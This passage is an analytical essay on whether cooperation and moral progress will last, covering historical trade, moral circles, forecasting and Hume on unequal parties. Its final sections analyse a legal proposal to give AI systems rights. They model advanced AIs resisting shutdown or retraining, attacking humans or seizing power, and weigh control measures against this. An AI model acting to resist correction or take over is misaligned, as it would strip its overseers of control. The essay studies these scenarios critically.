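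British captains and local traders at Old Calabar, in what is now Nigeria, also learned to trust each other. The captains handed over goods on credit and waited for the traders to deliver captives in return, often holding the traders' relatives as security. Repeated dealing gave both sides reason to keep their word to each other, as Adam Smith would have expected, but it did nothing for the captives.

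More trade made things worse for animals and human outsiders. As Europeans bought more sugar, planters bought more slaves, and over half of the 12.5 million Africans shipped across the Atlantic as slaves left in the eighteenth century. The growing meat trade has had a similar effect on chickens.

People can gain together without harming outsiders, as when two farmers swap a goat for grain or a town adopts a better plough. But the slave trade worked by the same mechanism as the farmers' swap. Traders look for gains between themselves, and whether they harm others depends on what they are trading and whether those others can object.

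### Merchants in South Asian ports

Trade does sometimes protect outsiders. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) examines an unusually good example, the South Asian towns where Hindus and Muslims traded in the Middle Ages. Muslims dominated shipping across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca created a huge textile market there that non-Muslims could not enter.

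Hindus in the ports therefore had reason to want Muslims around, even after terrible violence. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed an unknown number of people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so he could settle in the nearby port.

Jha counted riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, long after European competitors had broken the Muslim hold on shipping.

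| | Medieval ports | Other towns with natural harbours | All other towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 59 | 53 | 476 |
| Had at least one riot | 10% | 17% | 42% |
| Average number of riots | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

After adjusting for geography and medieval history, he estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. Between 1950 and 1995 they were still only about half as prone to riots. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, so one would normally expect more violence there.

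Muslim merchants may have chosen towns where people were already tolerant. The harbours help to test this, because storms forced medieval ships to use sheltered inlets, and an inlet has no effect on how tolerant the people nearby are. In the raw comparison, six of the 59 ports had a riot and nine of the 53 other harbour towns did, a difference that could easily be luck. But Jha's estimate held up when he compared only towns near the coast, and when he used the inlets to predict which towns became ports.

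Later trade in the towns can't explain the result. Ports that silted up and lost their shipping stayed about as peaceful as the others, while ports that became important only under colonial rule were not unusually peaceful. Jha thinks the medieval merchants' habits and organisations outlived their trade. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community long established in the port of Surat, fund clinics open to non-Bohras and help people of any religion after disasters and riots.

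Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from Surat, has a similar share of Muslims but a very different history. It grew rich as a capital under Muslim rulers, and its Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons. They lived in 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. More than 324 people died there in the Gujarat riots of 2002.

Jha draws out the conditions that made the difference:

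- The two groups offered each other different goods or services, so neither gained by driving the other out.
- Neither could steal or copy what the other offered. A Hindu could seize a Muslim's ship, but not his access to Mecca.
- The gains spread. Any Muslim could join the pilgrimage trade, and competition kept a few merchants from taking all the profit.

*What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, which introduces an interview with Jha, also lists the weaker group's ability to leave. If locals attacked a merchant, he could take his business to another port.

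When one of these conditions fails, people may mistreat even a useful group. Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in East Africa provided valuable services but worked through family and community networks that outsiders couldn't join. A small minority kept much of the profit and became a target. Spain's rulers relied on educated Jewish administrators until enough converts to Christianity could do the same work, then expelled the Jews in 1492.

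Planters depended on enslaved Africans more than any Hindu prince depended on Muslim sailors. But the planters could take the labour by force, the Africans couldn't leave, and almost none of the gains were shared with them. They suffered because they were needed, as chickens do. This is a serious problem for Wright's argument that interdependence brings tolerance. It seems to do so only under fairly demanding conditions, which are harder to meet when power is very unequal.

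Even in the ports the protection was limited. Several had their first riot between Hindus and Muslims after 1980, as national politics became more hostile. Jha's results show that a good arrangement between two groups can last for centuries after its original cause has gone, but not that it spreads to other groups or survives every change of government.

### Does caring about strangers take from one's family?

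Some people worry that we can widen our moral circle only by caring less about those closest to us. This zero-sum belief about concern has some intuitive force. According to Graham (2017), most people feel that they should put those close to them first and also care about others as far out as they can.

In a 2019 study by the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues, 131 Americans divided a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 categories. *Moral circles* (2024) reprints part of the instructions, which compared the units to a currency. A chart from the study later went viral, and commentators on the right used it to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

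When the number of units is fixed, anyone who gives more to whales has to give less to somebody else, so the task can't show whether caring more about whales means caring less about others. The researchers also ran a version with unlimited units, and the blog Patheos reports that liberals and conservatives differed in much the same way.

*Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (Law, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports newer studies that compare the two methods more directly. The first method was the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which lets people rate one entity highly without rating another lower. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, people who rated human outsiders highly tended to rate their relatives highly too (Dolan, 2026, *Viral heatmap gets it wrong*). Liberals had wider moral circles than conservatives, but politics typically explained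 only 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant beings.

When 899 people also divided 100 points of concern among the categories, liberals gave more points than conservatives did to plants and future generations, and slightly fewer to family and friends. Both groups still gave family and friends the most.

The ratings are good evidence that people don't have to stop loving their children in order to care about foreigners. They are weaker evidence against a small loss of concern for their children, because some people give high ratings to everything, which makes any two ratings positively correlated. The scale also stops at 3, so a mother whose concern for her son fell but remained very strong would probably give him a 3 both times.

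The two methods describe different things. People may have unlimited concern for others, but their money and time are limited. A man can care about both his sister and a stranger with malaria, but he can't give the same £50 to both. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* finds wider moral circles in two groups of unusually altruistic people than in a comparison group, so some people with wide circles do make such sacrifices.

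Law and colleagues also pooled four earlier online samples, totalling 3,201 Americans, who had rated AI systems such as supercomputers along with people, animals and coral reefs. Liberals and conservatives both put AI well below family and friends, but conservatives showed slightly more concern for it than liberals did, even though liberals had wider circles of concern overall. So people who are more concerned about animals and foreigners won't necessarily extend that concern to machines.

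## Whether the trend can be projected forward

The historical evidence is mixed. Even if people have, on balance, become more inclined to look for gains they can share, that doesn't mean they will continue to. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that inferring that a past historical trend will continue usually rests on a mistake.

### Laws and trends

Popper used thread to illustrate the mistake of treating a trend as a law, in a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*. Suppose threads of a certain kind break under any weight above one pound, and one breaks when someone hangs two pounds on it. The one-pound limit is a law that covers every thread of that kind, while the two-pound weight is a condition that happened to hold in this case. If threads in a workshop keep breaking, that is only a trend, and it will stop when people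 stop hanging heavy weights on them.

Marx saw a trend for societies to accumulate machines and other means of production. Popper pointed out that nobody should expect this to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He called theories that treat such trends as laws "historicism", and he accused historicists of lacking imagination because they couldn't conceive of circumstances in which their favourite trend would stop.

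According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance because the solar system repeats itself and is a long way from anything that could disturb it, but neither is true of human society. Societies also change as people learn, and nobody can know beforehand what people will discover.

The philosopher Hudelson replied that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible. Popper did accept predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as he wrote in a preface quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?* So anyone who expects attitudes to become more positive-sum should name the conditions and give some reason to think they will last. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that we can never be certain we have found all the conditions, so we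 can't say how long a trend will continue.

### Four causes and their conditions

| Proposed cause | What must persist | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Output grows faster than population, and most people share in it | Stagnation, population growth that catches up, or more competition for things nobody can produce more of |
| Dependence through trade | Each side offers something the other can't seize, copy or replace | New suppliers, machines that do the partner's work, or a large shift in military power |
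| Institutions that enforce agreements | Cheats expect to lose more than they gain | Civil war, corruption, or a state too weak to catch offenders |
| Moral reasoning | People have to justify themselves to others and are willing to act on the conclusions | Rulers who need nobody's consent, or conclusions that cost too much to follow |

Growth had only a small effect on zero-sum belief in the surveys, but it also gives people more to trade and less reason to fight, as long as they can have more without taking it from each other. *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, from CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, argues that targets for cutting carbon emissions can make important kinds of consumption zero-sum. If a country allows itself a fixed number of tonnes, a family that flies abroad leaves less of that allowance for everyone else. But people can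 often get the same thing with less carbon. Britain's emissions have roughly halved since 1990 while its economy has grown. The problem is worst where no clean substitute exists yet, as with long flights.

Countries that depend on each other through trade can stop doing so within a few years. In 2021 the European Union bought more than 40% of its imported gas from Russia. This mutual dependence didn't prevent Russia from launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. European governments then found other suppliers, and by 2023 Russia's share was below a fifth.

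A gradual change in institutions can have sudden effects. In the farmers' game, each farmer gains 1 by raiding, whatever the other does. Suppose the state fines raiders 2 but catches only a fraction p of them. The expected fine is 2p, so a farmer still gains by raiding whenever p is below one half. If the share caught falls from 60% to 40%, both farmers switch from trading to raiding, although neither has changed his view of the world. Something like this may have happened in Russia, where the homicide rate more than doubled between 1990 and 1994 as the Soviet state fell apart. Incomes also collapsed, so weaker policing was probably only part of the cause.

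Singer is right that people are unlikely to stop giving reasons, but his mechanism works best when they have to give them to someone who can object. People can also use reasoning to defend oppression. Defenders of American slavery wrote long books that drew on the Bible, Aristotle and the racial science of their day.

How confidently we can project the trend depends on whether it requires all four causes or only one. Suppose each cause has an 80% chance of lasting another century, independently of the others. The chance that all four last is then 41%, and the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. It is hard to say where the true figure lies between these, partly because the causes aren't independent. A war between great powers would damage growth, trade and courts at once, and would also make people less willing to consider the enemy's point of view.

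### Energy and values

In 1982 the archaeologist Ian Morris was working in a Greek village when an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked the man why she wasn't riding, and he said she didn't have a donkey.

Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, explains both the answer and the students' surprise by the way societies get their energy. He distinguishes three systems of values:

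| | Equality or hierarchy | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | Mostly value equality | Quite tolerant |
| Farmers | Value hierarchy | Less tolerant |
| Fossil-fuel users | Value most kinds of equality | Very intolerant |

The old man had the values of a farming society and the students had those of an industrial one. Pitetti (2017), reviewing the book in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, explains that communities whose values suit farming are more likely to survive than others, so nearly all farming societies end up with similar values. This is close to the basic model of Gavrilets and Seabright, in which beliefs follow the environment.

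If Morris is right, our present values will last only as long as they suit the way we get energy. He thinks they will probably stop being useful fairly soon, and that people will then adopt a fourth set. Tolerance of violence falls at every stage in his account, but equality declines with farming and returns with fossil fuels. His framework therefore gives no general reason to expect the next change to be an improvement.

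However, the link between energy and values looks too loose to support a forecast. In 1940, coal powered both democratic Britain and Nazi Germany. Morris could reply that selection takes time and that Nazi Germany lost. But if it took a world war to settle which values suited an industrial society, the theory would have been little help in predicting the result in 1940. It is also unclear why a new fuel should change what people value, since solar panels can power the same offices and factories as coal. A change in how much those workplaces need human workers would probably matter more.

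### Hanson's population arithmetic

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the period of rising incomes is a brief exception. In *This is the Dream Time*, he points out that income per head has risen only because total income has grown faster than population. He argues that total income must eventually stop growing and that population will catch up.

Suppose that income doubles every century, which is slow by modern standards. Over a million years, it would double 10,000 times, growing by a factor of about 10^3,010. Hanson estimates that our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Income would grow by a factor of 10^70 after 233 doublings, or about 23,000 years, and every atom in the galaxy would then have to support an economy as large as the whole world's today. Better designs can get more value from the same atoms, but it's hard to believe they could get that much.

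Population can keep growing even though people in richer countries have fewer children. Hanson notes that some groups, such as the Hutterites and the Mormons, have grown much faster than their neighbours. In a world of eight billion, if a group of one million grew by 2% a year while the number of other people stayed the same, it would be as large as the rest of humanity after about 450 years. Once the group made up nearly everyone, continued population growth of 2% a year with economic growth of 1% would halve income per head every 70 years. An income thirty times subsistence would fall to subsistence in about 350 years.

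Real groups don't grow so steadily. Some of their children leave, and Mormon families have become smaller. But Hanson's argument needs only one group that keeps growing, which is a modest requirement over tens of thousands of years. The one exception he allows is that strong central controls might prevent a return to subsistence. A commenter on the essay thought such controls likely, since whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes problems. That objection seems reasonable for a single planet but weaker for descendants spread across many stars. Falling birth rates, which Hanson discusses in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), could also delay the return to subsistence for a long time without preventing it.

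Hanson expects values to change along with incomes. He thinks people evolved to put more into charity and morals in good times because the allies and reputation they gain last into bad times. Rich people also suffer less than poor people for holding false beliefs. On this view, people show much of their present generosity to strangers because they are rich. Trade would also weaken as groups spread through space and rarely met.

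But poverty needn't make people hostile. When resources are fixed and everyone is near subsistence, raising children is zero-sum, because one family can raise an extra child only if another raises one fewer. Yet the Ju/'hoansi also had little to spare, and they shared meat and kept friends in distant camps. Hanson himself thinks our descendants will be "basically happy". His arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that growth can continue forever, but it is very weak evidence about the next few centuries.

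### Competition for rank

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch, the economist who coined the term "positional good", argued that as an economy grows and people satisfy their material needs, they compete more for things that growth can't supply. Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes Fred Hirsch's definition, which covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that either stay scarce however rich a society becomes or get worse as more people use them. The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* gives the examples of top jobs, pleasant places to live and front seats at the opera.

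Suppose ten houses in a town of a hundred households overlook a lake, and the ten richest households own them. If everyone's income doubles, the other ninety can offer twice as much for a view, but the ten owners can match them. The same people keep the houses, and the price of the houses doubles. People who use their extra income to compete for views might reasonably conclude that growth has not benefited them.

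If Hirsch is right, a rich society could become more zero-sum in its concerns even though its economy is strongly positive-sum. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper on Statistics Norway's website, disputes Hirsch's prediction. As people consume more, an extra meal or coat becomes less valuable relative to extra status, but prices also adjust, which may more than cancel this effect. The paper concludes that there is no reason in principle to expect more status-seeking in richer societies.

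Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, even regards competition for positional goods as a way of spreading the benefits of growth. This view has some merit, because a banker who overpays for a view of the lake passes money to the seller. The sale is positive-sum for both, but it doesn't add to the ten houses by the lake.

### Abundance and reflection

*Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, an online essay that lists arguments on both sides, gives two reasons to expect people to become more generous. Most people would like others to have good lives if it requires little sacrifice, and technology keeps reducing the sacrifice required. People with cooperative values may also outcompete aggressive people because they trust each other and waste less effort fighting each other. The essay also lists the opposite possibility, that people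 who value conquest and domination will spread their values more successfully.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse examine a more precise version of the argument from abundance in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Each extra pound people spend on themselves soon benefits them less, while a pound given to a good cause may do as much good as the one before. Suppose a woman's satisfaction from spending £c on herself is the natural logarithm of c, and each pound she gives away adds 1/100,000 to her satisfaction. The next pound she spends on herself adds about 1/c, which falls to 1/100,000 when she is spending £100,000, so she gives away any income above that. On an income of £50,000 she gives nothing, on £200,000 she gives half, and on £10 million she gives 99%.

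MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is a good argument that very rich people will eventually spend most of their money on whatever they don't tire of, which need not be other people's welfare. Someone might want to collect ever more galaxies, or to own more galaxy-scale works of art than a rival. They also point out that today's billionaires aren't especially generous. Their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they donate about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings.

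The other hope is that people will agree more once they have thought harder. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could settle the disagreement. A commenter on the *Considerations* essay argued that most bad values come from mistakes of this kind, which future reflection will correct. Others replied that people often have a motive for these mistakes, because they gain status in their group by showing that nothing can shake their faith. Such people may not want to reflect, or may use artificial intelligence to make their beliefs permanent.

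Reflection could also make people's moral views diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to two people walking from the same spot in directions that differ by ten degrees. After ten metres they are less than two metres apart, but after 100 miles they are more than 17 miles apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so they may agree now only because they haven't reflected enough for their views to diverge.

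### From moral progress to future agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy, women and sex have improved over the last few hundred years. But they give several reasons not to infer from this that most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to hold the correct moral view and act on it.

Growing agreement doesn't show that people are getting closer to the truth. We learned our values from the society that history produced, so we would approve of the direction of change wherever it had led. Something other than moral insight could also explain the agreement:

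- One large wave of liberal values may have spread by accident. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, a different set of values might have spread instead.
- Liberal values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies. In that case there is no reason to expect them to last in a world where human labour has no economic value.
- Globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming, because similar values make trade easier and war less likely.

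None of these would make moral progress continue. Pressure to conform can even change what people sincerely believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

The agreement may also be smaller than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the World Values Survey as evidence that societies generally shift towards secular values and self-expression as they industrialise. But Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the same survey in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) and found that countries' values have moved further apart since the 1980s, especially on tolerance and self-expression.

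Their next reason is that people overestimate past progress. It is often taboo to say that something has got worse, because that means defending an unpopular view. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a total utilitarian, who believes that the best world is the one with the most total well-being. A total utilitarian might regret the fall in family size, since more than a billion people would now live in the United States if American women had continued to have at least four children each. They could also regret mass imprisonment and factory farming. Few readers will share all these regrets, but most people who think about it can probably find some way in which the world has moved away from their own values.

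Finally, the causes of past progress may not be enough to produce the progress that remains. Oppressed groups won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. This is the strongest of the reasons given for doubting that peace will extend to very different kinds of beings, because it identifies a cause of past progress and explains why that cause won't work for chickens. The other reasons mostly show that past progress is weak evidence of future progress.

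However, they are asking whether people will achieve most of the value the future could hold, and they believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve that. Coexistence is a lower standard, because two groups can live in peace for centuries while disagreeing completely about what makes life worth living.

### Trade between people with different values

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. They imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because nobody else wants them as much. People can make similar bargains over moral aims. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, he can agree to start recycling if she stops dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved.

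The gains could be very large when groups want different things. If one group wanted an ordinary, comfortable utopia in our own galaxy and a smaller group of utilitarians wanted to use all the other galaxies, each could have nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay the indifferent majority to treat those minds well, if doing so were cheap.

This kind of hope doesn't require people to become more alike, and some similarities make bargaining harder. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares about the environment. Groups that want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes may have almost nothing to trade.

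Threats are a more serious problem. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who care about animals pay him. Their concern then leaves them worse off, because if he carries out the threat, the animals suffer, and if they pay, he has more to spend on things they don't value. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that carrying out even a small proportion of threats could destroy much of the value of the future. They also worry that a few people might hold all the power, or that a majority might ban what a minority values most.

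They are cautious overall. MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After working through these arguments, he estimates 5% to 10%.

### Would history turn out the same way again?

A trend is a better guide to the future if it would have appeared even if many details of history had been different. Imagine an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles near a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first ball drawn is red, red ends up in the majority three times out of four. In a long series of coin tosses, by contrast, the share of heads approaches one half whatever the first few tosses were.

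Processes like the urn are path-dependent, meaning that early accidents affect the final result. Gavrilets and Seabright's model behaves this way when conformity is strong. We see only one run of history, so we can't tell from a stable result whether a path-dependent process produced it.

The abolition of slavery is the most debated case. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that abolition may well have been contingent, and that slavery could still be widespread today if a few things had gone differently. He drew on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) connects the British campaign to the American Revolution. During that conflict, Britain and the colonists accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, which made slavery a test of Britain's character. A small network of Quakers and evangelicals was ready to take advantage of this.

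Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. If so, other industrialising countries would probably have done the same. But Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade.

If Drescher is right, the moral campaign mattered more. That doesn't necessarily make abolition an accident, since good arguments might persuade people in any version of history. But Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, had already argued against slave-owning in the fourth century, and no abolition movement followed for about 1,400 years.

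The number of countries that abolished slavery is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, British pressure led many of them to act. Brazil, for example, did little to enforce its ban on importing slaves until British warships attacked slave ships in its harbours in 1850, so Britain and Brazil shouldn't count as two separate tests.

Some countries ended forced labour more independently. Russia, for example, freed its serfs in 1861, after losing the Crimean War to Britain and its allies, because the tsar feared revolt and wanted a modern economy and army. So a country could end one kind of forced labour without a mass campaign like Britain's. This makes it more likely that slavery would also have declined if history had gone differently, though perhaps much later.

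Slavery might not have stayed abolished. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France didn't abolish it for good until 1848. Slavery had largely died out in England by about 1200, yet English merchants became leading slave traders five centuries later. In the twentieth century, when almost every government had outlawed slavery, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany each made millions of people do forced labour.

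## Models of coexistence between parties of unequal power

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that the rules of justice don't apply between two parties when one can't punish the other for mistreating it. The weaker party may still be useful to the stronger, as people are to a government that forces them to work. If Hume was right, two very unequal kinds of beings could have a great deal to gain from each other and still not live in peace.

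### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume argues in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he mainly means respect for property. If nature gave everyone all they wanted without effort, nobody would need rules about who owns what.

Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He sees our relations with animals this way. He adds that Europeans were tempted to see the Indians they conquered the same way, and then abandoned humanity as well as justice. This example suggests that the weak cannot rely on the strong to treat them gently.

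The creatures could be useful to us and still fit the passage's description. They might be excellent farmers, and we might gain by buying their grain. But we would have no selfish reason to pay for grain we could simply take.

In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), the philosopher Annette Baier notes that this requirement of rough equality was new. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as the conditions of justice.

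Many philosophers object that such a theory leaves out those who most need justice. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, gives the examples of children, people with disabilities and future generations. She points out that stronger people can become vulnerable too, but they still count as rough equals because their weakness isn't permanent. This difference affects whether self-interest can protect the weak. A farmer who might break his leg next year gains from a custom of feeding the injured, but nothing from extending it to someone who will never be able to help him.

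In *Strategic Justice*, Peter Vanderschraaf tried to fill this gap with a model in which people can settle into a custom of helping the vulnerable. Robert Sugden replied in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that the custom isn't mutually advantageous. Suppose villagers shun anyone who refuses to feed an invalid. Each villager does better to feed him than to be shunned, but the healthy villagers would all do better under a custom that left him out. Sugden concludes that, on Hume's theory, they owe the invalid help out of humanity and not justice.

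Suppose a village has a custom of feeding an invalid who can't retaliate if he is neglected. He is safe as long as the villagers enforce the custom on each other. So Hume was too quick to infer that the weak can rely only on the kindness of the strong, at least where there are several strong parties. The custom could still collapse if the villagers agreed to drop it.

Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, defends Hume against the philosophers Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum by denying that Hume built mutual advantage into his account of when justice applies. If Hope is right, one can accept much of Hume's explanation of property and still think that justice protects people with nothing to offer. But even with a better theory of what the strong owe the weak, we still wouldn't know whether the strong would act on it.

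### Trade or seizure

Suppose a stronger party gains 5 a year by trading with a weaker one, and has a discount factor of 0.9. This means it values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now, a gain in two years at 81%, and so on. It may do this because it is impatient, or because the relationship might end. Trade is then worth

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50

It could instead seize everything the weaker party has, which is worth 60 but costs 20 in fighting and damage.

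| | Value of trading | Value of seizing | Better for the stronger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 50 | 60 − 20 = 40 | Trade |
| Seizure costs only 5 | 50 | 60 − 5 = 55 | Seizure |
| Trade brings only 3 a year | 30 | 60 − 20 = 40 | Seizure |

Trade can be positive-sum in all three cases, but it prevents seizure in only one. The stronger party may turn to seizure because it has acquired better weapons or found a cheaper supplier. It may also do so because it has become less patient. With a discount factor of 0.85, trade in the original case is worth about 33, which is less than seizure is worth.

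The weaker party can sometimes prevent an attack by offering the stronger one better terms. If seizure costs 5, terms that bring the stronger party 5.6 a year make trade worth 56, which is again more than it would gain from seizure. A growing gap in power may therefore worsen the weaker party's terms long before it leads to an attack. But the weaker party can make this concession only while its gains from trade are large enough to cover it.

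### Legal rights for AI systems

Human law might be able to make trade a better choice than conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein argue that governments should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. Their aim is to protect humans, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

They have in mind AIs that can plan strategically and whose goals differ at least somewhat from ours. These AIs are strong enough to have some chance of defeating humans, but not strong enough to do so without risk. The law currently treats AI systems as property. A company will want to shut down or retrain one that pursues its own goals, and the AI has reason to resist, since it can't achieve those goals once the company has switched it off or changed them. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown and retraining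 as attacks by humans, and represent the situation like this, with the AIs' payoff first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. The numbers reflect four assumptions: the winner can use whatever the loser had, fighting destroys resources, striking is better than being struck, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model gives little independent evidence that conflict is the default.

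Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little to lose. A right not to be deleted might seem more promising. Humans would still make the AIs work, but would treat them well enough that they would do better by obeying than by fighting. With payoffs of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans, neither side would gain by changing course.

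That arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack brought the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to keep the AIs from rebelling. Humans would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, so they would prefer to leave them alone, and the AIs could then gain by attacking. The right also benefits AIs only at humans' expense, which gives humans a reason to withdraw it later.

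Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Courts can enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to fight, since the winner of a war could ignore the courts. In the model, each side gains 3 from each deal, so after 1,667 deals each has 5,001, more than either could get from a one-sided attack.

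Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Each side therefore needs some assurance about what the other will do. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still get more by controlling the AIs, because giving up that larger gain is more convincing than a promise.

Jha's study of South Asian ports is evidence that trade can reduce hostility between groups of humans. So is an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither is much evidence about a party that could learn to do everything its partner does. That ability would remove one of the conditions that protected the merchants in Jha's study.

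### What future deals are worth

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed. That isn't true if the discount factor is constant. With a factor of 0.9 per deal, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a total value of 30, far less than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. Trade is worth more than the attack only if the factor is above 0.9994.

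How much patience this requires depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, they need only value a gain next year at a little over 80% of the same gain today. If they trade once a year, they must value next year's gain almost as much as today's. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the argument holds only if yearly gains from trade are large compared with what an attacker could take.

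The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000 however much it earned from trading beforehand. In a shorter version in the article's appendix, each side earns 12 from three rounds of trade, while a one-sided attack brings 10. A party that has traded for two rounds already has 8, so if it kept those gains and attacked in the third round, it would end up with 18, more than it would earn by trading in all three.

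A war might destroy some of what the attacker had gained, but not all of it. For example, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers, and after a war it would still know the ones it had found. The prospect of future trade restrains such an AI. Trade also makes the world richer, so there may be more to seize later, but the prize in the model stays fixed at 5,000.

Despite these problems, peace can still be the better choice if the two sides expect to trade indefinitely and don't discount the future much. But past cooperation is a weaker safeguard than the sum of 1,667 deals suggests.

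Another worry is that AIs could spend their earnings on weapons or computing power and attack once they were strong enough. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, such AIs would attack even without rights, so rights can only postpone the war. They admit that a later war against a stronger enemy could be worse. If conflict isn't the default, rights could create a new danger.

They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would be barred from improving themselves without human oversight, buying political influence or copying themselves freely, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. Courts could fine AIs that broke these rules, since AIs would now have property to lose. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs tried to take over. That could do great harm to AIs and much less to humans,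 and in the trade-or-seizure example it would make seizure less attractive.

### Gains from trade without a living wage

Humans must also have something that AIs want. They could sell land or minerals, but only once. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty.

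By the same reasoning, Betty can charge at most $500, because Alice will do the work herself if the price is higher. The first row of the table gives their example, and the other rows change Alice's abilities.

| Time Alice would need | What Alice earns per hour | Most that Betty can charge for an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $1,000 | $500 |
| 30 seconds | $1,000 | $8.33 |
| 30 seconds | $100,000 | $833 |

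In the second row, both still gain if Betty does the tax return for $8. But if her food and rent cost $10 for every hour she can work, she can't live on what she earns. Comparative advantage guarantees some price at which both gain, but not that the weaker party can survive on it.

The third row illustrates Salib and Goldstein's reply. As AIs become more capable, the work they do best becomes more valuable, so they lose more by spending time on anything else. Human wages could then rise even though AIs had become better at every job. This would happen if the value of the AIs' other work grew faster than their speed at human jobs.

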